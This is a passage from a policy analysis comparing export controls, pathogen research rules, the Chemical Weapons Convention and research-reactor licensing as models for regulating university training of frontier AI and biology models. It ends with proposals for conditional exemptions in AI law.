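| January 2025 US rule on weights (withdrawn) | No licence | Licence usually needed | No licence |
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Duties may begin |
| California SB 53 | No transparency report | No report if the partner is helping to develop or test the model | Transparency report |

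Export controls are meant to deny an advantage to particular countries, and a licence can't do that once a result is public. AI safety laws address harm that anyone might cause, and publication increases the number of people who could cause it.

This reasoning justifies exempting information that is already public, but it is a poor reason to exempt information that scientists only intend to publish, because a licence requirement could still stop that from spreading. The better argument, from Directive 189, is that American science is strong because scientists exchange ideas freely, and that officials who want secrecy can classify the work. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If a company pays for a university's training run, officials usually can't classify the result, so the directive's main safeguard is missing.

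The argument from scientific exchange is also weaker for model weights than for papers. A scientist who reads about a dangerous experiment still needs skill and equipment to repeat it, but anyone who downloads a model gets a working system that the developer cannot recall.

BIS already makes an exception for files that work as soon as someone downloads them. Under section 734.7, some encryption software and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver remain controlled even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of specified hazardous models, although developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment, as a law professor challenged controls on encryption code in *Junger v. Daley*.

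The current test also gives a careful laboratory less protection than an open one. If scientists withhold weights because they might be dangerous, the weights become subject to the export regulations. This has little effect while no export control category covers weights, but it would matter again if BIS restored one. The regulations do offer a useful compromise, which lets researchers voluntarily submit their work for government review before publication and keep the exemption if they release it in line with that review.

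### Applying the test to the two cases

In the joint-training case, the export rules treat the university and the company alike. The weights are exempt, however capable the model is, if both partners are free to publish them and intend to, but not if the company can veto publication. If the partners publish their training method but keep the weights secret, only the method is exempt.

Under the withdrawn rule, secret weights from a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence for most foreign destinations. Today the partners could send them to most countries without one, though not to certain military users or blacklisted organisations. The foreign students on the team could work on results that the partners meant to publish, but the company would have to keep controlled information about its chips from some of those students. If the company responded by insisting on an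 all-American team, the whole project could lose its exemption.

The laboratory in the biology-model case intends to publish its weights, so the American rules would not require a licence. BIS controls some biological software, such as programs that design genetic sequences and run the machines that build them, but publication would generally exempt that as well. But the regulations separately restrict Americans from supporting biological weapons programmes, so a scientist who knowingly helped such a programme use the model could break the law even though the weights were public.

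A Dutch laboratory with the same model would have less certainty. Officials could argue that the weights were technology for producing a listed pathogen and that designing biological material was a practical goal. The laboratory could answer that a general model of DNA or proteins is not specific to any pathogen, which is probably the better argument. If officials disagreed and the laboratory applied for a licence to be safe, receiving one might prevent a court from deciding whether it had been necessary, as happened to Fouchier.

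## Pathogen research: lists, review boards and funding conditions

American rules on dangerous pathogens apply to universities as well as companies. Universities do much of the work, so an academic exemption would defeat the rules' purpose. A single experiment may have to satisfy three sets of rules. The Select Agent Regulations have the force of law and cover anyone who holds a listed organism or toxin. The NIH Guidelines cover institutions that receive money for genetic research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Federal policies on dual-use research also apply as a condition of funding, and the government replaced them in July 2026.

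### The select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The next year Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress then tightened the rules and restricted who could have the listed agents, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains.

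The federal select agent list has about 60 entries, including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and plague. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) requires a registered institution to appoint a Responsible Official, control access, train staff, keep records, admit inspectors and report any theft, loss or release. Possessing a listed agent without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

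At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved to handle listed agents. The FBI checks each person's records before approval, and that year it identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, seven of them because they were in the country illegally. These checks can find a criminal conviction but cannot show what a trusted insider intends to do. The FBI eventually concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an experienced anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial.

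Registration is not enough for two kinds of experiment, which also need written approval in advance. Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* (2019) describes them as:

- giving a listed organism resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control;
- making DNA that contains the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which at present means only botulinum toxin.

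The programme can punish a university severely. In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium, and the university did not report the infection for more than a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended all of the university's select agent work in 2007, and the university paid $1 million to settle the case. By contrast, a New York university that lost control of a frontier model it had trained for academic research would probably not have to report the incident under the RAISE Act.

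### Biosafety committees

NIH issued its first Guidelines in 1976, after scientists had voluntarily paused some early genetic engineering experiments. The Guidelines cover research that makes or uses recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. An institution that receives any NIH support for such research must follow the Guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects that a company or foundation pays for. NIH can suspend or end funding if the institution doesn't comply.

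Each institution sets up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. Low-risk experiments are exempt or need only a notice to the committee. Experiments that modify more dangerous microbes need the committee's approval before they start, and a few also need approval from NIH.

These rules don't cover work on pathogens that haven't been genetically modified. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy on biohazards in general (*Request for Comment*, 2026), which would cover natural pathogens as well as modified ones and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would apply to any institution with any NIH funding, whoever paid for the project. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

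### Dual-use policies from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" in March 2012, during the dispute over Ron Fouchier's airborne bird flu. The words "of concern" limit the term to life sciences research that someone could misuse with little or no modification. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 agents and toxins, and required federal agencies to review the projects they funded. A second policy, which took effect in September 2015, made universities review such work too.

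Neither policy covered equally dangerous experiments with organisms outside the list of fifteen. In May 2024 the government replaced both with the much broader *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which combined a longer list with a category for any pathogen that an experiment might make capable of causing a pandemic.

| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
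|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms covered | 15 agents and toxins | All select agents, many other dangerous pathogens, and anything that might become a pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent |
| Experiments covered | 7 kinds | 9 outcomes for listed agents, 4 for pandemic pathogens | 7 outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow |
| Can the government fund the most dangerous work? | Yes, after review | Yes, after review | No |
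| Who reviews a project after the university? | The funding agency | The funding agency, and its parent department for pandemic pathogens | The funding agency and a single independent federal body |
| Purely computational work | Not covered | Voluntary review by the university | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" |

Universities had prepared to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous" research of this kind, suspended federally funded projects that might qualify, and gave officials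 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

They missed that deadline by more than ten months. Reason (2025) quoted a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts and saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later.

The new policy bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to useful treatments, and recreating an extinct one. The government can fund an experiment that only might have such an outcome, but must review it first. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes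 this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences.

The new policy is less strict about AI than the old one. The 2024 policy encouraged universities to assess any computational model that could directly enable someone to design a pandemic pathogen or a novel biological agent, and to decide whether the project should go ahead and, if so, how to share the results. The 2026 policy has no such recommendation. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. If a federally funded scientist then proposes to make one of those designs, the policy applies to that experiment.

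The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission.

### One experiment under review

Suppose a professor wants NIH to pay for a study of whether a shorter course of a common antibiotic cures plague in mice. The result could help doctors, but bacteria that survive the treatment might become resistant to it. The plague bacteria carry an added gene that makes them glow so the team can follow the infection.

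The university must have registered to hold plague bacteria, and everyone with access must have passed the FBI's check. Its Responsible Official describes the study to the Federal Select Agent Program, which decides whether the study is a restricted experiment. Program staff consider whether the team will use normal therapeutic doses, whether the design will select for resistance, and whether anyone will keep the surviving bacteria. They may consult a committee of government scientists. They can refuse permission or attach conditions, and the professor would probably improve her chances of approval by agreeing to destroy any resistant bacteria.

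Because of the glowing gene, the university's biosafety committee must also approve the containment arrangements before work begins.

The 2026 policy requires the professor herself to decide whether the study counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and to attest to her decision in writing. Drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. NIH can't fund the study if there is a "substantial risk" of resistance and serious harm to society could follow, but it can if resistance is merely possible. The policy sets the lower standard at a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, but it does not define a substantial risk. The professor could therefore lose all federal funding for the study over an unclear distinction.

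If she decides that the study needs review, it goes through these steps:

1. The professor and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official certifies the application.
2. NIH checks the professor's classification. If it is considering funding the study, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
3. The independent federal body reviews both, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. Its members must include experts in biosecurity, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields.
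4. NIH makes the final decision. If it funds the study, the plan becomes a condition of the grant.

The plan can require the team to change the experiment, restrict laboratory access, improve cybersecurity, or warn a journal before submitting a paper. The university committee must check compliance at least once a year. If the professor later realises the work may be in the prohibited category, she must stop immediately and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. After a violation, she or the university can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

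New grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly lied to get federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. A graduate student who saw a professor hide a dangerous experiment would have a legal route and a financial reason to report it, unlike a student in the same position under New York's RAISE Act.

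Part of the process is confusing because the policy allows potentially dangerous research after review but defines the risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. Taken literally, this definition requires the plan to remove the risk that made the study eligible for review. Under the 2024 policy, NIH could have funded the study if the likely benefits justified the risks and NIH had approved a plan to manage them.

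### What regulation did to anthrax and Ebola research

The best evidence on the burden these rules place on research comes from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and tracked who wrote them and which institutions worked together. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that isn't a select agent, for comparison.

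The numbers of papers and authors rose after 2002, but research funding rose much faster. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) gives the figures for anthrax, and *Study* (Moseman) gives those for Ebola. Dividing $1 million by the number of papers it funded gives the average cost of a paper.

| | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million afterwards | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper afterwards |
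|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

Scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. They had to record precise volumes even when moving microbes between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that it had taken her about a month to get access to a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter even the lower-security laboratory used for training.

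The laws probably raised costs, but the fall in papers per dollar overstates their effect. NIH's spending on biodefence rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in 2003. Much of an increase that large will go to new buildings, less experienced teams, and vaccine development that produces few papers. Papers also appear several years after the grants that fund them. Klebsiella research had neither the new rules nor the sudden increase in money, so comparing it with anthrax research can't separate the two effects.

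Some of the harm critics predicted did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass departure of American scientists, no fall in collaboration within the United States, and no concentration of research in a few institutions. But Dias and colleagues found that authors entered and left the regulated fields more quickly, which did not happen in Klebsiella research. In case studies, Berger (2018) also lists abandoned projects and lost training among the possible harms of the rules, and these are hard to detect by counting published papers.

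The benefits are even harder to measure. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and no member of the public is known to have fallen ill from it. But such deaths were rare before 2003 too, and no unregulated group of similar laboratories exists for comparison. The record also includes serious mistakes that happened not to kill anyone. In 2015 the Army discovered that staff at its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing they had killed the samples.

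These figures are a poor guide to what AI rules would cost, because select agent rules require guards, locked rooms and background checks, while the state AI laws mainly require reports. A hazard-based AI law that required universities to secure model weights against theft would be much closer in cost to the pathogen rules.

### Privately funded research

Funding conditions don't cover a company or private institute that takes no federal money. The 2026 policy strongly encourages such organisations to set up similar reviews, and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal money. A company that never wants a grant can ignore this. The policy acknowledges that the government needs new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function work.

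Universities have less freedom, since almost every research university depends on federal money. Those with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous experiments funded by other sources and report them to the government each year, but they don't have to stop them. A foundation could still pay a university for an experiment that NIH is forbidden to fund, as long as no other law prohibits the experiment.

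The Select Agent Regulations partly fill this gap because they apply regardless of who funds the research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the latest federal policy on screening synthetic DNA covers only federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, Nextgov reports.

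### Lists and definitions

Lists can take years to include new hazards. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but regulators did not make its virus a select agent until 2012. Lists may also omit dangerous parts of a listed organism. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the select agent rules for covering only whole genomes, which leaves out shorter sequences that might still be hazardous.

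Regulators can reply that they review the list every two years and can remove agents as well as add them. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, announced that three species of *Brucella* would leave the list in January 2025, so an infection like the one at Texas A&M would no longer have to be reported to the programme.

A broad definition can cover new organisms without being updated, but it can also cover work that few people consider dangerous. The 2024 policy excluded the bacterium that causes tuberculosis from its list of agents. After the 2025 order, the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

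Even some supporters of strict rules dislike the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long called for tighter oversight, told reporters that it might prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. Her claim about motive is hard to test, but the definition is broad enough to worry cautious university lawyers.

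With a list, the tuberculosis researchers would have known in advance that they were exempt. The 2024 policy combined a list for known agents with a definition for possible pandemic pathogens. This combination therefore seems better than either alone, though nobody had time to find out how well it worked.

### Universities that review themselves

These dual-use policies all rely on scientists to identify their own risky experiments and on universities to check them, although both want the grant. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of using subjective interpretations of earlier policies to evade oversight.

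The main argument for local review is that the people nearest to an experiment understand it best. A national board that examined every biology proposal would also need a very large staff, since NIH alone receives more than 50,000 grant applications a year. The 2026 policy keeps the local committees but adds checks on them. NIH must look for risky proposals that scientists failed to flag, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous.

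These audits are optional, and an auditor who reads only the proposal may miss what happens later in the laboratory. The select agent programme has a stronger check, since its inspectors made 196 inspections in 2024. They know which laboratories to visit because registration is compulsory.

### Applying the rules to the two cases

None of these rules would require the laboratory in the biology-model case to get approval before training its model or publishing the weights. Select agent rules cover some synthetic DNA and RNA, such as material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but a file of weights is not genetic material. The NIH Guidelines apply only to physical molecules and organisms. NIH's proposed replacement would cover biomedical research with biohazards in laboratory settings, so it would not apply to the model either.

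If the laboratory applied for federal funding, the professor would still have to evaluate the project under the 2026 policy, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. She could truthfully attest that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, since such research requires work with a biological agent. But the government would have a record of the project, which it would not get under the state AI laws.

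If the government listed China as a country of concern, federal money could not support any part of the project that a Chinese university carried out in China, even if the model was harmless. But an entirely American team could use federal money to build a much more dangerous model and publish it.

The main argument for exempting computational work from oversight is that a design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and making it has its own rules. A federally funded laboratory that wanted to make viruses from a model's designs would have to evaluate that experiment and might need several approvals. The argument is strong when the same scientist designs and builds the organisms there, but weak when a model's weights are published, because someone else can download them and do the laboratory work where no American funding conditions apply.

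The joint-training case falls outside the pathogen rules because training a general-purpose model is not life sciences research and involves no biological agent. This would be true even if the finished model could give expert help with a biological weapon.

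## Chemical and nuclear research: small quantities and lighter licences

The international treaty on chemical weapons and the American law on nuclear reactors both apply to universities, but they regulate research more lightly than other work. The treaty lets laboratories make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals it covers with few formalities, much as a compute threshold excludes small AI models. The reactor law requires a university to get a licence but directs the regulator to impose as few requirements as safety allows.

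### Gram limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the most potential as weapons and the fewest peaceful uses, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Scientists still need small amounts, for example to test antidotes and detectors. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (defence against chemical weapons).

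A country may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within those limits, a site's duties depend on how much it makes and why.

| Type of site | Limit per year | Purposes | Duties under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | The national ceiling of 1 tonne | All four | Government approval, limits on equipment, declarations, inspection |
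| One additional facility for protective work | 10 kg | Protective | Government approval, declarations, inspection |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Government approval, declarations, inspection |
| Small laboratories | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No declarations or routine inspection |

For each site above the small-laboratory limit, the government must declare every year what the site made, how much it used and what it expects to make next. Inspectors then check whether the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". For example, a laboratory director who made five kilograms of sarin to calibrate a few detectors would have to explain the excess. The check gives inspectors evidence of purpose that doesn't depend on the scientists' own account.

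The purpose limits still apply to small laboratories. A team that makes 20 grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks can't use the allowance, because that is protective work. Countries can also be stricter than the treaty. British law, for example, requires a licence to make or possess any Schedule 1 chemical.

About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is roughly 10,000 lethal doses. The treaty's negotiators were mainly worried about armies, which would need tonnes, and left individual poisoners largely to national law. The state AI laws treat more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident as a catastrophe, so a limit set with armies in mind would be much too high for those laws.

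The list also changes slowly. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, notes that governments first amended the list in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England the year before. The treaty had always banned Novichoks as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical intended for use as one, but the gram limits had not applied to them until then.

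### What a university needs to run a reactor

Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) covers reactors for research and development. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" needed to protect security and public safety, and to permit "widespread and diverse" research.

NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024) counts 29 operating research and test reactors under the agency's oversight. NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* lists 24 run by universities and colleges. The smallest reactors produce 5 watts of heat. The largest university reactor, in Missouri, produces 10 megawatts, while a typical commercial reactor produces 3,000.

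Even for a 5-watt reactor, a university must submit a safety analysis and get a construction permit before building it and an operating licence before running it. The NRC completes a round of inspections every year for reactors of 2 megawatts or more, and every two years for smaller ones. Its inspectors review the experiments as well as the equipment. Each reactor's operators must pass a written exam and a practical test, and their licences are valid only for that reactor.

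Security requirements depend on how useful the material would be to a thief and how much of it the university has. Since 2001 they have generally included staff screening, access controls and alarms. The NRC restricts highly enriched uranium, which a thief might use in a bomb. A 1986 rule requires universities to switch to low-enriched fuel once a suitable type and federal funding for the change are available. A federal programme supplies the fuel for 25 university reactors, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *RRI Annual Report 2021* (2023).

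Some university research reactors have only one part-time employee, and the larger ones have four or five full-time staff. Small academic teams can therefore work under a licence, which weakens the argument that laboratories without lawyers need a complete exemption. But the NRC found that university staff usually handled licensing alongside their normal jobs and were often slow to answer its questions, which added to a long backlog of renewals. The agency started looking for a simpler process in 2008, and the resulting rule took effect in January 2025. Under the rule, licences for research reactors no longer expire, but universities must update their safety analyses at least every five years.

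The same rule removed a 10-megawatt threshold above which the NRC had generally treated reactors as testing facilities, which have stricter requirements. The NRC conceded that nobody had explicitly documented the technical basis for this figure, and that a reactor's power does not reflect its safety features. The classification now depends on whether a hypothetical accident could expose someone to more than 1 rem of radiation, about as much as an abdominal CT scan.

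### The KRONOS reactor at the University of Illinois

One current project closely resembles the joint-training case. In March 2026 the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign applied to build KRONOS, a research reactor designed by the company NANO Nuclear Energy. Under the *Regulatory Engagement Plan* (Gokaldas, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), the university would own and operate the reactor and hold the licence, while NANO would be a full partner in every phase. The university plans to use some of the heat and electricity on campus but not to sell them. NANO hopes to supply reactors to data centres, though Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026) reports that none of its disclosed agreements is binding.

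The reactor would produce 45 megawatts of heat, more than four times as much as Missouri's. Even under the lighter rules, the NRC asked for more work on the reactor's graphite and shutdown systems in its letter accepting the application for review, *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*. If the university gets its construction permit, it will still need an operating licence, and NANO expects an application for that in 2028. By contrast, the university would probably have no duties under Illinois's AI act if it trained a frontier model.

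NANO would gain a working demonstration of its design, but building the same reactor for a data centre would require a separate, commercial licence. Nuclear law therefore closes the gap that New York's RAISE Act leaves open for companies that buy a university's model.

In 2019 Congress also limited commercial sales by research reactors by amending section 104(c). An operator may recover at most 75 per cent of its annual costs by selling energy and services other than research and education, and energy sales may cover at most 50 per cent. An auditor could check these percentages much more easily than a judge could decide what New York means by "academic research". But payments for research don't count towards the limits, so one company could still pay for most of what the reactor does.

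### Sharing nuclear technology with foreigners

The Department of Energy controls American help with foreign nuclear programmes under 10 CFR Part 810. Like the Commerce Department's export rules, the regulation covers technology shared with foreign colleagues inside the United States and exempts the results of fundamental research.

The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* treats corporate-sponsored research as exempt if the university is free to publish the results, but not if the sponsor can first remove anything it wants to keep as a trade secret. In one example, a university is modelling a new reactor design, following earlier research with a foreign-owned company. The department considers the work exempt because all the results will be public, but warns that this could change if the company began withholding results or if the project expanded into areas such as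 reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

Brookhaven National Laboratory tells its staff that the agencies define fundamental research slightly differently, so export officers have to know which agency's rules apply. For nationality, the Commerce Department considers a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the Department of Energy considers all of them. A student who is a citizen of both France and Iran could therefore need permission under one agency's rules but not the other's.

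Nuclear law also keeps some information secret even if scientists promise to publish it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never made a final ruling on whether this rule is constitutional. No comparable American law covers the weights of dangerous AI models.

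### Why compute is harder to control than chemicals or fuel

Compute thresholds work most like gram limits while a model is in training, because training needs hardware that an inspector could find and count. For example, 25,000 H100 chips could reach 10^26 operations in three months, and with their servers and cooling they would draw about 35 megawatts, as much as nearly 30,000 American homes. The inspector would have more trouble telling what the chips were computing.

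The comparison is much weaker once the model exists. Making another 100 grams of sarin takes more ingredients and time, but copying a model costs almost nothing. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. While a national ceiling on sarin limits how much harm the country's stock could do, a ceiling on training compute doesn't limit how many people can run a model after its release.

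The amount of compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved it about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 5.5 × 10^23, roughly what Meta used for its largest LLaMA model in 2023. The cost would fall from $112 million to about $620,000, even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is uncertain, and some improvements may help large models more than small ones. The treaty's limits don't become outdated in this way, because a gram of VX is as poisonous now as it was in 1997.

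Regulators could respond as the NRC did and replace the size threshold with a direct measure of risk. The NRC could do this because engineers can calculate how much radiation would escape in a severe accident, but no equivalent calculation exists for an AI model. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but they may miss an ability that a more skilled user would find or that someone could add later through fine-tuning.

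Section 104(c) also makes sense because an accident at a research reactor would usually affect only a small area. According to the NRC, the emergency planning zone is often just the room that contains the reactor. A frontier model would be equally dangerous whether a university or a company trained it, and stolen weights could be used anywhere. Legislators could still give universities lighter duties in order to protect research or save staff time, but they couldn't cite low risk as the reason, as they can for small reactors.

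Physical limits also do little to control dangerous designs. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including VX and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known nerve agents. The scientists made none of them, so there was no quantity to measure or declare under the treaty.

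### Applying both approaches to the two cases

The treaty's limits apply to each facility. If a university and a company each made 60 grams of a listed chemical at the same laboratory, the total would be 120 grams and the laboratory would need approval. A similar rule for AI would cover the joint-training case even if each partner supplied exactly half of the 2 × 10^26 operations, a split that would leave both outside California's law. But the rule would have to add up the operations for each model, not each building, because the partners could train one model across two data centres.

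Under a licence like the one for research reactors, the university would need permission before training the model and again before using it. The company would need its own licence for a commercial version. A cap on the university's sales would achieve less, because the company could put the model into its own products without the university selling anything.

The biology model is far below the state threshold, which makes it like a small laboratory's work in one respect. But the treaty's gram limits apply only to chemicals that governments have listed as dangerous. A similar limit for biology models would need a lower threshold, a list of hazardous capabilities, or both.

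A licence would work better if this laboratory kept the weights on its own servers instead of publishing them. Inspectors could then check who had access and whether the safeguards worked, as they do with reactor fuel.

The treaty also restricts transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals more tightly than their production. A country may send them only to another member country, which may not pass them on to a third. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, even if the chemical comes from a laboratory small enough to be exempt from declaring its work. The main exception is for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use, where notice is due by the time of the transfer. An AI law that took this approach could let the university train its biological model without any paperwork but require notice before it published the weights.

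## Proposals for a conditional exemption in AI law

A conditional exemption would excuse a university from a frontier AI law only while it met certain conditions, such as publishing its findings or keeping its model weights secure. New York's exemption sets almost no conditions except that the work be "academic research", which it does not define. Reformers have published detailed plans for some alternatives, mainly on pathogen data, review boards and access for safety researchers. Legislators would have to draft the others by adapting clauses from related laws.

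### Defining academic research by its terms

A law could treat a project as academic only if the team published its findings, no company had exclusive rights to the results, and neither the university nor its partners used the model commercially. Lawyers have some experience with such tests, because the research exemptions in American export controls already depend on freedom to publish, and those in EU copyright law depend on who gets the results first.

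This definition is attractive because a regulator can apply it before training starts, by reading the sponsorship contract to see whether a company will get the weights early, without guessing what the scientists want. New York's AI office, DIGIT, could require each university that relies on the exemption to file a short certificate with the contract attached. The filing might take a contracts office a few days, but losing sponsors who want exclusive rights would be a much greater burden on a laboratory. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, has already warned that the RAISE Act could drive companies out of university collaborations, and it could make the same complaint about this definition with better reason.

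Legislators would have to specify which results must be open. If these included model weights, a laboratory with a hazardous model would have to publish its weights to keep the exemption. Legislators could instead require the laboratory to publish its findings and methods, but let it withhold the weights on safety grounds.

These terms would stop a company from donating chips to an exempt project in return for early access to the model, but a professor could still publish the weights, leave the university and found a company that uses them, because everyone else would have had the same access.

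### Keeping incident reports and security

Legislators could instead exempt universities from safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits, but still require them to report critical safety incidents and protect their model weights from theft.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with spending tiers, comes fairly close to this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents. The framework, annual audit and registration requirements begin at the $1 billion tier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures spending over 36 months, so a university could pay for four training runs of about $225 million each, like the one in the joint-training case, and stay in the lowest tier.

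Unlike the state acts, the bill requires a report of any unauthorised access to weights, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post by the safety group Canary, gives the deadline as 72 hours. Officials might therefore hear of a theft before anyone misuses the model.

The bill makes weight security part of the framework, so a university in the lowest tier would not have to protect its weights. Adding that duty would be the expensive part of this proposal. Hundreds of people may use a university's computing cluster, so researchers might have to move their model to separate machines. Three security engineers, at an assumed $250,000 a year each, would add less than one per cent to the cost of a $112 million training run, but they would cost a third as much as the whole training run in the biology-model case. A university that planned to publish its weights would have to protect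 them only until publication.

Officials would have little ability to check. Canary points out that the bill gives them no power to demand documents and omits the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. It proposes including the lowest tier in the register, which would at least let officials see which universities had trained frontier models. It also proposes letting officials lower the compute threshold, which the bill only allows them to raise.

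The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on any frontier model, including a university's, that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a suspension would do little once the university had published the weights.

Keeping these two duties would fix the worst feature of New York's exemption, which is that a university does not have to tell anyone if its frontier model is stolen. But a company could still avoid the transparency report by letting its academic partner release a model.

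### Ending the exemption for hazardous capabilities

Governor Newsom's working group on frontier models wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that useful thresholds are compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Compute is easy to measure, but capability is closer to what deserves scrutiny. Under a capability rule, a university would lose its exemption if, for example, its model could predict which changes would make a pandemic virus more transmissible, however little compute the model had used.

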